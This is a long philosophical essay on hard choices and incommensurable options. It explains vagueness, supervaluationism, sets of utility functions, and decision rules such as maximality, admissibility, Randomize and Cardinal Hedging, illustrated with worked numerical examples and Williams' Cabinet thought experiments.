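The example shows that the officers may have to act in the same way in both cases, but Chang's claim is about whether the question stays open after they have acted. Her contrast is not very clear here, because she has granted that putting a borderline man in the "bald" pile doesn't make him bald; it is still indeterminate whether he is. She could reply that counting him as bald at least contradicts nothing, whereas counting banking as better contradicts the fact that the two careers are on a par, but this reply assumes that parity exists.

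Williams accepts that hard choices leave a remainder and argues that indeterminacy leaves one too, once enough is at stake. He imagines that Alpha will step into a cabinet that scrambles her mind and body until there is no fact about whether Omega, the person who steps out, is still Alpha. Alpha will enjoy a holiday and some luxuries beforehand, and she must choose whether Omega or Beta will do forced labour in return for them. Beta is definitely somebody else and would work only half as hard for half as long. Alpha ought to choose Omega if Omega is Alpha, because Omega will then have had the benefits, and Beta if Omega is someone else, because Beta would suffer less.

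This case has the features that Chang finds in hard choices. Cutting Beta's labour from a day to 23 hours doesn't settle the matter, and tossing a coin would seem callous. Alpha may choose either person, in the weak sense that neither choice is definitely wrong, but if she acts as though she were Omega now, she can't consistently act as though she weren't later.

Williams explains the remaining perplexity by pointing out that Alpha has in effect judged, without any grounds, whether she is Omega. Someone else in her position could reach the opposite judgement by the same method, and each would think the other had acted wrongly. Alpha therefore has reason to distrust her method and to keep reopening the question. We don't notice this problem when we sort bald men into piles, because nothing depends on the result.

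Chang replies that she is not trying to explain anxiety, and her example of the finger paintings suggests that high stakes are not essential. This weakens Williams's explanation of why baldness seems different. It doesn't affect his other point, because two people who settle an indeterminate question in opposite ways disagree even when neither cares much about the answer.

### A hidden ranking

Broome and Williams both assume that a borderline question has no settled answer. Epistemicists think it always has one, even if we can never know it. For example, they think some exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest. If they are right, and unranked options are borderline cases, staying and leaving have a hidden ranking too. Elson says most of his argument would still hold if epistemicism were true, but it would then be unclear whether he was explaining incommensurability or denying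 that it exists.

| View | "Leaving is better than staying" | "One is better, or they are equal" |
|---|---|---|
| Hard incommensurateness | false | false |
| Soft incommensurateness | neither true nor false | true |
| Epistemicism | true or false, but we can't know which | true |

The second statement can be true on the soft view because each sharpening ranks the two options, though different sharpenings rank them differently.

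Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *The Case for Comparability*, defend a general version of that statement for every comparative in natural language. Applied to "good", the principle is that if two things are each at least as good as themselves (a condition that presumably sets aside things to which "good" doesn't apply), then one is at least as good as the other. They argue that we need this principle to explain why several patterns of inference are valid, and that exceptions to it would have absurd consequences. In a companion paper, they note that many philosophers reject the principle but it is a common assumption in the semantics of comparatives. If they are right, there is no hard incommensurateness. Their principle doesn't help us choose between the soft view and epistemicism, since it is true on both.

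Chang finds it hard to believe that, for every pair of careers, there is a fact about whether one more dollar would make the first better than the second. She also imagines a world in which one option is always at least as good as the other, though it may be hard to find out which. People there could discover what they ought to do, but they could decide it for themselves only by picking between exact equals. Chang also uses this thought experiment against the vagueness view, but it counts mainly against epistemicism. On Broome's view, the student's values don't settle whether he should stay or leave, so he still has something to decide. On the epistemicist view, he may choose as carefully as anyone could and still choose the worse option without ever being able to find out.

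## How can a vague goal be represented as a set of precise ones?

Broome thinks it is indeterminate whether staying is better than leaving, but definitely true that one is better or the two are equal. He can hold both views because he accepts *supervaluationism*, a theory of vagueness on which a vague word has many admissible precise versions. Applied to goals, the theory replaces one ranking that has gaps with a set of rankings that usually have none.

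### Making a vague word precise

The philosopher Kit Fine gave the theory its best-known form in 1975. Piggins and Salles (2007), in *Instances of Indeterminacy*, illustrate it with the word "old". We could make the word precise by counting people as old from the age of 60, or from 65. Starting at 10 is not admissible, because ten-year-olds are clearly not old. A claim is determinately true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, determinately false if false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. If Jim is 64, "Jim is old" is indeterminate. "Jim is old or Jim is not old" is determinately true, because every sharpening counts him as either old or not old.

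Sharpenings also preserve the logical links between borderline claims, which Fine called *penumbral connections*. If Jim is slightly older than John, no sharpening makes John old and Jim not old. If a blob is on the border between red and pink, some sharpenings make it red and others make it pink, but none makes it both. Fuzzy logic, which gives every claim a degree of truth between 0 and 1, loses these links. Its usual rule gives "P and Q" the lower of P's and Q's degrees. If someone is poor to degree 0.5, "this person is poor and not poor" is half true, although it is a contradiction. The links also matter for comparisons, because within each sharpening "better than" must be transitive and two options can't each be better than the other.

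Supervaluationists can also explain what is wrong with the argument that, since one more pound never makes anyone rich, a person with £1 million is not rich. On every sharpening of "rich", some particular pound makes the difference, so that premise is false. But the crucial pound varies between sharpenings, so no particular pound determinately makes someone rich.

### Two criteria and a range of weights

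A sharpening of a goal is a utility function, which assigns each option a number. The admissible functions form a set U. Option A is determinately better than option B when u(A) > u(B) for every u in U, and determinately equal to B when u(A) = u(B) for every u in U.

Suppose a goal has two criteria, on which an option scores x and y. The option's value is w·x + (1 − w)·y, and any weight w from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible. The economist Amartya Sen proposed using such a range of weights to compare people's well-being, where the criteria might be health and literacy.

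| Option | Value at w = 0.4 | Value at w = 0.5 | Value at w = 0.6 | Better than B when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = (4, 8) | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 | |
| A = (8, 4) | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 | w > 0.5 |
| A+ = (8.5, 4.5) | 6.1 | 6.5 | 6.9 | w > 0.4375 |
| A++ = (9, 5) | 6.6 | 7.0 | 7.4 | w > 0.375 |

The value of A is 4 + 4w and the value of B is 8 − 4w, so A is better only when w is above 0.5. Some admissible weights are above 0.5 and others are below it, so A and B are unranked. A+ is worth half a point more than A at every weight, so it is determinately better than A but still unranked against B. A++ is determinately better than B because it is worth more at every admissible weight. Improving A by the same amount on both criteria makes it determinately better than B once the improvement exceeds 0.8.

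The claim "A+ is better than B, or B is better than A" is determinately true, although neither half is. The first half is true when w is above 0.4375 and the second when w is below 0.5, so at least one of them is true at every weight. Broome makes a claim of this kind about Sartre's student, who could travel to England by a safer or a more dangerous route. If both journeys are unranked against staying, then either the safer one is better than staying or staying is better than the more dangerous one, but there is no answer as to which of these is true.

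This creates a problem in logic, which Roberts explains in *Supervaluationism Without Gaps*. Most supervaluationists hold that a claim is true only if it is true on every sharpening. We can then infer "A+ is determinately better than B" from "A+ is better than B", and "B is determinately better than A" from "B is better than A". Ordinary proof by cases would then let us conclude that one half of the claim above is determinately true, which is wrong. Supervaluationists therefore have to restrict proof by cases. Roberts would rather keep the sharpenings and stop equating truth with truth on all of them.

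Rabinowicz (2008) concludes in *Value Relations* that we need a set of whole rankings, not a range of values for each option. Joshua Gert had proposed comparing ranges in a similar way, for the strengths of preference that reason permits. In the example above, the values of A and B both range from 5.6 to 6.4, and those of A+ from 6.1 to 6.9. Gert's rule counts one option as better only if its lowest value exceeds the other's highest, so A+ does not count as better than A, although it is worth more at every weight. A weaker rule, which requires only that both ends of the range be higher, wrongly counts A+ as better than B. Both rules fail because the ranges don't show which values the options have at the same weight.

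### What the representation theorems prove

The example started with a set of weights and derived a ranking with gaps. Economists have studied the reverse problem of whether every reasonable ranking with gaps has a set of utility functions that represents it. They usually consider preferences over *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to prizes. Here u(p) is the expected utility of lottery p, the average utility of its prizes weighted by their probabilities, and p ≽ q means that the agent finds p at least as good as q.

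Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences are complete and satisfy a few other axioms, there is a single function u such that p ≽ q exactly when u(p) ≥ u(q). They remarked in 1944 that a theory without completeness was possible and would need utility with many dimensions, but they did not develop it.

Aumann kept a single function and gave up half of the connection. His u satisfies two conditions:

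- if the agent prefers p to q, then u(p) > u(q);
- if the agent is indifferent between p and q, then u(p) = u(q).

The converses can fail. In the example, the function with w = 0.5 meets both conditions, but it gives A and B the same value and ranks A+ above B, although the agent has no preference in either case. So we can't tell from this function which pairs the agent leaves unranked. In a 1964 correction, Aumann also reported that one of his theorems was false as stated, though it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption. He published another correction in 2019.

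Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, recover the full connection by using a set of functions. They assume the following:

- *Preorder*: every lottery is at least as good as itself, and ≽ is transitive.
- *Independence*: if p ≽ q, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves the order unchanged.
- *Continuity*: if one sequence of lotteries approaches p and another approaches q, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then p ≽ q.
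- *Compactness*: the prizes form a compact metric space, a technical condition that any finite list of prizes satisfies.

They prove that preferences satisfy independence and continuity if and only if there is a closed and convex set U of continuous utility functions such that

p ≽ q if and only if u(p) ≥ u(q) for every u in U.

"Convex" means that U contains every weighted average of its members. The result does not depend on completeness, which holds only when all the functions in U order lotteries in the same way. Dubra and colleagues also show that one of Aumann's functions always exists under their assumptions. They build it by adding up functions from U with shrinking weights. The sum gives each lottery a single number, so it doesn't show which pairs of lotteries the original preferences left unranked.

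*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* examines a weaker continuity condition, which is enough to guarantee a set of functions when the space of lotteries has countable dimension, but not when the dimension is uncountable. The difference doesn't matter for a finite list of prizes.

The theorem differs from supervaluationism in one detail, the treatment of ties. The option (8.8, 4.8) ties with B at w = 0.4 and beats it at every other admissible weight. On Dubra and colleagues' definition, the agent prefers this option to B because it is at least as good as B on every function and better on some. On the supervaluationist definition, it is not determinately better than B because it is not better at w = 0.4. The same is true of Alf, who is definitely at least as good a philosopher as Beth but not definitely better.

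A more important limitation is that preferences between pairs don't fully determine the set. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same larger set, once we add constants, multiply by positive numbers, take sums and include limits. So an agent who considers only the weights 0.4 and 0.6 has the same preferences between pairs as an agent who also considers every weight in between. The two sets can still support different claims about which option is best. If we add a compromise option C = (6.1, 6.1), which is worth 6.1 at every weight, C is the best of A, B and C when w is between 0.475 and 0.525. On the full range, it is therefore indeterminate whether C is best. If only 0.4 and 0.6 are admissible, C is determinately not best, even though neither A nor B is determinately better than C. The theorem guarantees that a suitable set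 exists, but it doesn't determine which functions are real sharpenings of the agent's goal.

### Sharpenings, permissible preferences and conflicting commitments

The theorem also leaves open what the functions in U stand for. On Broome's view, they are sharpenings of the vague word "better". Some may leave some pairs of options unranked, but at least one must be complete. If every sharpening left A and B unranked, their incommensurateness would be hard, which Broome denies.

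Rabinowicz's set contains the preference orderings that reason permits. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in all of them, and the two are on a par if some orderings rank the first higher and others rank the second higher. They are incomparable if every permissible ordering leaves them unranked relative to each other. The definitions would be circular if preferring something meant judging it better, so Rabinowicz treats preferences as dispositions to make a reasoned choice. In response to objections, *Value Relations Revisited* (2012) replaces the orderings with permissible assignments of degrees of favouring, which makes the model more like a set of utility functions.

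The philosopher Isaac Levi, in a book also called *Hard Choices* (1986), starts from conflict within an agent. Each of an agent's value commitments limits how the agent may evaluate the available options, but together they may still allow several evaluations. Agents often have to choose before resolving such a conflict. A rational choice then need not be optimal, only what Levi calls *admissible*.

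| Reading | What each member of the set is | "A is better than B" | Choosing A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broome | a sharpening of "better" | indeterminate | borderline permissible |
| Rabinowicz | a preference ordering that reason permits | false | definitely permissible |
| Levi | a way of evaluating that the agent's commitments allow | unresolved | admissible |

Piggins and Salles find the same contrast in Sen's work on inequality. Sen counts one distribution of income as more unequal than another when every relevant measure of inequality agrees. A supervaluationist would accept that but add that the claim "this distribution is more unequal" is neither true nor false when the measures disagree.

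Broome and Rabinowicz differ most clearly about permissibility when one option improves. Suppose an agent can have B or some version of A. For Broome, permissibility comes in degrees, so choosing B becomes less permissible as A improves. For Rabinowicz, choosing B remains fully permissible until every permissible ordering ranks the improved A above B, and then it is forbidden. Broome's account seems more natural here, because a reason to choose A should affect how permissible B is even before that reason becomes decisive.

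Rabinowicz's and Broome's accounts are closer on combinations of preferences. On Rabinowicz's view, preferring B to A+ is permissible and so is preferring A to B, but no single permissible ordering contains both preferences. Broome would say it is definite that at least one of the corresponding choices is wrong, but indeterminate which. The agent's situation looks more temporary on Levi's account than on the other two, because the agent may later resolve the conflict and drop some ways of evaluating the options.

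### Why a set is not a probability distribution

If we treat the admissible weights as rival hypotheses and give each a probability, averaging over any such distribution produces a single weight, and so a complete ranking. If the average is 0.5, A and B are exactly equal and A+ is better than B. This makes sense to an epistemicist, who can ask how likely each weight is to be correct. If no weight is correct, it is not clear what the probabilities would measure.

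Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, illustrates the difference with another version of the cabinet story. Alpha, who is entirely self-interested, is about to enter the cabinet, and Omega will come out. A broker offers Alpha an investment that costs $100 now and will pay Omega thousands. Alpha could instead spend the money on a party.

| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else |
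|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

First suppose that the cabinet gives its occupant a 50% chance of survival. Investing has an expected utility of 0 and refusing has −40, so Alpha should invest. Investing is better whenever the chance of survival is above 10%. Now suppose that the cabinet makes it indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. The four utilities can stay the same, but there is no chance of survival to weight them by. Alpha may know everything about the cabinet and still have no reason to give one column a weight of 50% rather than 5%.

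Giving every weight equal probability doesn't help, because the result depends on how we describe the range, even when the admissible sharpenings stay the same. A beats B on exactly half of the weights from 0.4 to 0.6. We could instead describe each weight by how many points of y one point of x is worth, which is w/(1 − w). This exchange rate runs from about 0.67 to 1.5, and A beats B on 60% of that range. If we use how many points of x one point of y is worth, the figure falls to 40%.

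Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, attach numbers to the members of the set, but not as probabilities. They compare the permissible orderings to the members of a jury. One option is "almost better" than another if nearly all the jurors rank it higher. Their example has four populations, each much larger than the one before. People in the first spend their lives listening to Bach, in the second to Strauss, in the third to Kenny G, and in the fourth to a local army band. The jurors disagree about where muzak begins, but each thinks that more listeners can make up for slightly worse music and that no number of listeners can make up for the drop from music to muzak.

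| Muzak begins with | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| the army band | Kenny G, Strauss, Bach, army band |
| Kenny G | Strauss, Bach, army band, Kenny G |
| Strauss | Bach, army band, Kenny G, Strauss |

Two of the three jurors prefer Strauss to Bach, two prefer Kenny G to Strauss, and two prefer the army band to Kenny G. But all three prefer Bach to the army band. So "almost better" is not transitive, but "better" is, because "better" requires a unanimous jury. With more populations and more jurors, the majority at each step can be as close to unanimous as we like.

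Hájek and Rabinowicz use this structure against Derek Parfit's argument that a long series of apparent improvements leads from a population with excellent lives to a huge one with lives barely worth living. In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) reply that the proposal can avoid that conclusion only by accepting serious drawbacks.

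Hájek and Rabinowicz also allow some jurors to count for more than others. The weights satisfy the rules of probability, but they represent how much consideration an ordering deserves, not how likely it is to be correct. Hájek and Rabinowicz find the weights by working backwards from the value judgements they already accept. This avoids an arbitrary choice between descriptions of the range, but the weights then can't independently support those judgements.

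### What makes a sharpening admissible?

The set itself has the same problem, even without weights on its members. Roberts says that a sharpening of a word must include every clear case, exclude every clear non-case, and never include one thing while excluding another that clearly fits the word better. Clear judgements about options can limit the weights in a similar way. If A++ is clearly better than B, every admissible weight must be above 0.375. If A+ is not clearly better than B, at least one admissible weight must be 0.4375 or lower. So the bottom of the range lies between 0.375 and 0.4375, and further judgements could narrow it down. But a range found this way only summarises the judgements, so it can't explain why A and B are unranked.

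An explanation would have to come from somewhere else, and each reading suggests a different source. Supervaluationists usually appeal to our understanding of what the vague word means, and Piggins and Salles describe admissibility as a primitive of the theory. But if Chang is right that people who weigh the parts of justice differently hold rival theories of justice, the meaning of the word may not tell us which theories to include. Rabinowicz needs norms for preferences, and he can't derive them from facts about which option is better, since he defines "better" in terms of those norms. Levi has the easiest task, because an agent's own commitments determine the set. But these commitments may be vague too, and bad commitments would produce a bad set.

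Whatever the source, it is unlikely to yield a limit of exactly 0.4. If it did, improving A by 0.8001 on both criteria would make it determinately better than B, but improving it by 0.7999 would not. It is hard to believe that a vague goal has such a precise threshold. Piggins and Salles point out that Broome's view also has a sharp transition, though from true to indeterminate rather than from true to false, which Broome regards as softer.

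The standard response is to make the set vague as well. If the bottom of the range could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.42, the improvement needed to make A determinately better than B is somewhere between 0.64 and 0.96. It is then indeterminate whether an improvement of 0.8 makes A determinately better. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow for it by letting the class of permissible orderings have several precise versions. But 0.38 and 0.42 are exact numbers too, so the same problem arises one level up, and adding more levels only postpones it.

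It may be better to accept that some of the precision belongs to the model and not to the goal. Hájek and Rabinowicz say this about their numerical weights, which they compare to the purple that a map might use for Australia. It seems reasonable to treat the edges of the set the same way, as long as we rely only on results that don't depend on exactly where they are. If the bottom of the range is anywhere from 0.38 to 0.42 and the top anywhere from 0.58 to 0.62, A and B are unranked, A+ is better than A but unranked against B, and A++ is better than B. Only options such as (8.8, 4.8) change status as the edges move.

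## What should an agent choose when the precise versions of its goal disagree?

A goal can rule out many options even when its admissible versions disagree. In the weights example, an option has two scores, x and y, and the weight on x may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. An agent that can have A = (8, 4) or B = (4, 8) should not choose D = (5.5, 5.5), because D is worth 5.5 at every weight and A and B are never worth less than 5.6. The agent also should not choose A if it can have the improved version, A+. If we plot options by their two scores, the options unranked against B fill two narrow wedges that cover about an eighth of the plane. Every option outside the wedges, except those on their edges, is determinately better or worse than B.

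That makes the problem look smaller than it is. People tend to discard the clearly worse options early, so the remaining options are mostly better on one criterion and worse on another. Once only A and B are left, the sharpenings don't all agree on which is better.

### Maximality and admissibility

*Maximality* allows the agent to choose any option that no available alternative beats on every sharpening. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* states the rule for agents with a set of probability distributions, and tentatively traces it to Sen's work in 1970. Levi's *admissibility* is stricter, allowing only options that are best, or tied for best, on at least one sharpening.

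The two rules agree when there are only two options. If B does not beat A on every sharpening, then on some sharpening A is at least as good as B, and so is best. With three options, the rules can disagree. Suppose the agent can also choose C = (5.9, 5.9), a slightly poorer compromise than the one in the previous section.

| Option | Value at w = 0.4 | Value at w = 0.5 | Value at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
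| A = (8, 4) | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| B = (4, 8) | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| C = (5.9, 5.9) | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

C is better than A at weights below 0.475 and better than B at weights above 0.525. Neither A nor B beats C at every weight, so maximality allows C. But at every weight the better of A and B is worth at least 6, which is more than C is worth, so C is never best and admissibility forbids it.

If the agent chooses C, it is determinately true that it could have done better, but no particular option is determinately better than C. Defenders of admissibility think the first fact is enough to make the choice wrong. Defenders of maximality think the choice is wrong only if there is a particular option that is determinately better.

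According to Williams, Levi adds a further step in which the agent chooses, roughly, the admissible option with the best worst case. Here A and B tie, because each could be worth as little as 5.6. C has a better worst case, but it has already failed the admissibility test.

### The Cabinet, Caprice and Randomize

Williams defends a test like Levi's with a case in which it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega. Alpha can either invest money for Omega's benefit or spend it on a party. Williams adds up four utilities: −100 for Alpha's life up to the Cabinet, +100 for any further years, +100 for riches and +10 for the party. Investing is therefore worth 100 if Alpha is Omega and −100 if she is not, while the party option is worth 10 if she is Omega and −90 if she is not.

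Investing is best on one sharpening and refusing is best on the other, so the rule Williams calls *Caprice* lets Alpha do either. He takes the name from Brian Weatherson, whose paper *Decision making with imprecise probabilities* concludes that all earlier proposed rules were incoherent and offers a more modest one.

Caprice would also let Alpha refuse every time, or invest only when the prize exceeds some threshold. Williams wants to exclude these fixed policies. Alpha would be treating Omega as someone else if she always refused and as herself if she always invested, but it is unsettled whether Omega is her. He thinks a threshold makes sense only if identity comes in degrees or is merely unknown. He therefore adds a rule called *Randomize*: Alpha's chance of making each choice should equal the proportion of sharpenings on which she should make it. If we wiped her memory and repeated the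 offer many times, she would sometimes invest and sometimes refuse.

Williams tests Randomize on colour words, treating each statement as a choice that goes well if the statement is true. The rule predicts that people will be more likely to call a borderline patch "red" the redder it is. It also predicts that they will nearly always deny that one patch is red and the next, almost identical patch is not, because very few sharpenings draw the line between the two. An epistemicist would expect people to doubt such a claim rather than deny it. Randomize's prediction seems right, and it would help explain why the steps of a sorites argument are so tempting.

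Randomize is harder to apply to goals. A beats B on half of the weights from 0.4 to 0.6, but on 60% of the corresponding exchange rates, so it is unclear whether the agent should choose A with a probability of 50% or 60%. Williams allows for a measure that fixes the proportions, but nothing in the goal seems to determine that measure.

Randomize also requires a distinction between choosing at random and choosing to toss a coin. Suppose someone offers Alpha a few dollars, worth 1 unit of utility, to let a fair coin decide. If Omega is Alpha, tossing the coin is worth ½(100) + ½(10) + 1 = 56. If Omega is someone else, it is worth ½(−100) + ½(−90) + 1 = −94. Tossing the coin is best on neither sharpening, so Alpha is not allowed to do it, even though choosing at random would give her the same chance of investing without the extra dollars. Williams admits that this is puzzling. His explanation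 is that someone who chooses at random makes up her mind, which constrains her later choices, whereas someone who tosses a coin is trying to stay neutral.

The ban on the coin depends on which sharpenings we admit. Williams admits only two here and thinks it would be ad hoc to add averages of them, whereas Levi's sets include averages. One such average gives 10% of the weight to the case where Omega is Alpha and 90% to the other. It values investing and refusing at −80 each and the coin at −79, so Levi's test would allow Alpha to toss the coin.

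Williams draws a similar conclusion about medicine. Suppose a patient is on the border between life and death, and doctors can give an expensive, excellent treatment, a cheap, mediocre one, or none. If the doctors just didn't know whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible compromise. But if there is no fact of the matter, the expensive treatment is best on the sharpening that counts the patient as alive, and no treatment is best on the one that counts the patient as dead. Williams's rules forbid the cheap treatment because it is best on neither.

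These rules also seem too insensitive to what is at stake. If we raise Omega's prize from 100 to a million, refusing is still best on the sharpening where Omega is someone else. So Caprice still permits Alpha to refuse for a party worth 10, and if the two sharpenings count equally, Randomize still gives her a 50% chance of refusing. Williams could reply that a stranger's prize is worth nothing to Alpha, however large. But it is indeterminate whether Omega is a stranger, and a rule that gives the same advice at every prize above 10 ignores how much Alpha stands to lose if Omega is Alpha.

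### Can permissibility itself be indeterminate?

Williams uses "permissible" in a weak sense. On one version of his view, it is indeterminate whether reason requires Alpha to invest, just as it is indeterminate whether she is Omega. Her choice is permissible only in the sense that nobody can criticise it without favouring one sharpening over another. He compares it to an act that carries no legal penalty, whether or not it is illegal.

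*A decision theory for imprecise probabilities* (Rinard 2015) applies supervaluationism to what an agent may do. Rinard is responding to *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010), which argues that perfectly rational agents always have precise probabilities. She represents an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions and treats each function as a sharpening. An action is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every function, and determinately impermissible if it is impermissible on every function. Otherwise, it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible. She thinks other philosophers overlooked this view because they assumed that a decision theory must classify every action as permissible or impermissible.

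Rinard's view leaves open whatever the sharpenings leave open, but it gives the agent no guidance on what to do. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, illustrates the need for guidance with a promise. You remember exactly what you said to Mary at a party, but your words were ambiguous and you were rather drunk, so it is a borderline case of promising to vote for her as party president. You now find that Fred's policies are much better. If promises bind absolutely, you ought to vote for Mary if and only if you promised to. That may be true, but it doesn't help you decide how to vote, and neither would any further fact about what happened that night.

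Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, therefore distinguishes what is permissible from what is *choiceworthy*. He considers two principles that connect them:

- *Conservative*, which he finds implicit in Rinard's work: determinately permissible options are choiceworthy and determinately impermissible options are not. If it is indeterminate whether an option is permissible, there is no fact about whether it is choiceworthy.
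- *Liberal*, which he attributes to Williams: if any options are determinately permissible, only those are choiceworthy. Otherwise, every indeterminately permissible option is choiceworthy.

Bales rejects both because of a single case. Alice is about to enter the Cabinet, and it is indeterminate whether After-Alice, who will come out, is Alice. Alice has three options. Wealth pays After-Alice $20,000, Pittance pays After-Alice $1, and Generous makes After-Alice watch as Alice's brother Bob receives $100,000. Alice hates Bob and would rather he stayed poor, but if she has to watch, a sense of duty makes her value money for him as much as money for herself. She doesn't care how much money anyone else has.

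| Sharpening | Alice's ranking |
|---|---|
| After-Alice is Alice | Generous, then Wealth, then Pittance |
| After-Alice is someone else | Wealth and Pittance tied, then Generous |

Choosing Pittance would be absurd, since Wealth is better on one sharpening and just as good on the other. But Pittance is tied for best on the sharpening where After-Alice is someone else, and no option is best on both. Liberal therefore implies that Pittance is choiceworthy, while Conservative implies that there is no fact about whether it is.

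Bales says one option *indeterminacy-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one. He argues that a dominated option is never choiceworthy. This undermines Williams's claim that nobody can criticise Alpha's choice without taking sides, because we can criticise Pittance by looking at both sharpenings together. Maximality also needs a small correction, because Wealth does not beat Pittance on *every* sharpening.

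Bales mentions a possible reply for Rinard's side. A defender of Conservative could say that we find Wealth more appealing than Pittance, but that this is only a fact about our psychology, and there is still no fact about whether Pittance is choiceworthy. This seems hard to accept. Alice prefers Wealth because with Pittance she might lose $20,000 and can't gain anything, which looks like an ordinary reason, not a quirk of her psychology.

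### Bertha and the price of a hedge

Excluding dominated options does not settle whether an agent may choose a compromise. Under ordinary uncertainty, people sometimes have good reason to choose an option they know isn't the best, because each option that might be best could also turn out very badly. Bales thinks it is reasonable either to accept or to reject the same reasoning when the goal is indeterminate, and offers principles for both positions.

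*Modest* is for people who reject compromises. It treats determinately permissible and impermissible options as Conservative does, and counts an indeterminately permissible option as choiceworthy if and only if nothing indeterminacy-dominates it. *Ordinal Hedging* allows compromises by counting every undominated option as choiceworthy, even if it isn't best on any sharpening.

Bales then describes a bad compromise that Ordinal Hedging allows. Bertha, who is entirely self-interested, will enter the Cabinet in a week, and After-Bertha will come out. Bertha can choose Before, which gives her $100 now; After, which gives After-Bertha $1,000; or Both, which gives her and After-Bertha $50.01 each.

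| Option | Bertha's gain if After-Bertha is Bertha | Bertha's gain if After-Bertha is someone else | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Both | $100.02 | $50.01 | $150.03 |
| After | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Both comes second on each sharpening, and neither alternative dominates it. But compared with Before, it leaves Bertha two cents better off on one sharpening and $49.99 worse off on the other. Ordinal Hedging ignores the sizes of these differences because it uses only the order of the options.

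Under Bales's last principle, *Cardinal Hedging*, the agent adds up each option's value on all the sharpenings and chooses an option with the highest sum. The principle never permits a dominated option, and it rules out Both. It also requires Bertha to choose After, although she gets nothing if After-Bertha is someone else. Bales doesn't decide between Modest and Cardinal Hedging.

### Does adding up the sharpenings restore a precise objective?

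Cardinal Hedging scores each option with a single sum, so it ranks every pair of options. An agent that applies it to the weights from 0.4 to 0.6, counting them equally, behaves exactly as if 0.5 were the correct weight.

| Rule | Choosing from A, B and C | Choosing from A+ and B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | any of the three | either |
| Admissibility | A or B | either |
| Conservative | not C; indeterminate for A and B | indeterminate for both |
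| Modest | A or B | either |
| Ordinal Hedging | any of the three | either |
| Cardinal Hedging | A or B, which tie | A+ only |

If A is improved even slightly, Cardinal Hedging requires the agent to choose it over B. The rule also gives Alpha an exact threshold for investing. If Omega's riches are worth r to her when Omega is Alpha, the sum is r − 100 for investing and −80 for refusing, so she must invest whenever r is above 20.

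A defender can say that the sum ranks options only by choiceworthiness, and that the agent's values still leave A+ and B unranked. We can make this distinction in theory, but the agent's choices no longer show it, so anyone watching would take the agent to have a precise objective.

The sum also depends on information that the sharpenings may not contain. Multiplying all the values on one sharpening by a positive number doesn't change any of its rankings, even of gambles, but it can change the sum. With the original weights, A and B tie, because each option's values at the two ends of the range sum to 12. Suppose we instead fix the weight on y at 1 and let the weight on x be w/(1 − w), which doesn't change the agent's goal. At the two ends, A is then worth about 9.3 and 16, and B about 10.7 and 14. A's sum is about 25.3 and B's about 24.7, so A wins.

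This difficulty is easy to miss in Bertha's case because dollars supply a common scale. Bales acknowledges that anyone who accepts Cardinal Hedging must explain where its values come from. He also allows some sharpenings to count for more than others, perhaps because After-Alice resembles Alice very closely. That might be reasonable for personal identity, but it is unclear what would justify counting some weights on fairness and survival more than others.

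Epistemicists have a better reason to average. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams imagines an outcome that is worth 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, when it is borderline whether the condition holds. An epistemicist who is 50% confident that it holds can value the outcome at 0.5, and so prefer an alternative worth 0.8. But Williams thinks this works only for uncertainty about facts, because uncertainty about what is valuable should not affect what an agent ought to do. If he is right, even an epistemicist can't simply average over rival weights for the arts and relieving suffering.

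### A gamble that every sharpening favours

None of these rules yet says how to value a gamble whose possible outcomes are unranked. Caspar Hare introduced a simple case in 2010, which philosophers call *opaque sweetening*. A fair coin decides what the agent gets:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| L | A | B |
| R | B+ | A+ |

A+ is (8.5, 4.5), as before. Let B+ be (4.5, 8.5), which improves B by the same amount. If each sharpening values a gamble by its expected value, then at weight w:

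u(L) = ½(4 + 4w) + ½(8 − 4w) = 6

u(R) = ½(8.5 − 4w) + ½(4.5 + 4w) = 6.5

R is better by half a point at every weight. The same happens for any improvements, because

u(R) − u(L) = ½[u(A+) − u(A)] + ½[u(B+) − u(B)],

and both differences on the right are positive on every sharpening.

The agent also knows that the coin will land heads or tails. If it lands heads, R gives B+ and L gives A, which are unranked because B+ is better than A only at weights below 0.5625. If it lands tails, R gives A+ and L gives B, which are also unranked. Either way, the agent will not prefer what R gives to what L gives.

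*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) describes this as a conflict between two principles. *Stochastic Dominance* requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if it offers the same chances of better outcomes. For example, a coin toss that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails is better than one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails, even though it pays less on tails. This principle favours R. *Statewise Maximality* allows an agent not to prefer a gamble if, however things turn out, the agent won't prefer its outcome. This principle allows the agent not to prefer R.

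### Would knowing how the coin landed help?

One argument for Statewise Maximality is that an agent may defer to its better-informed self. The agent knows that it would not prefer R if it knew how the coin had landed, so it seems free not to prefer R now.

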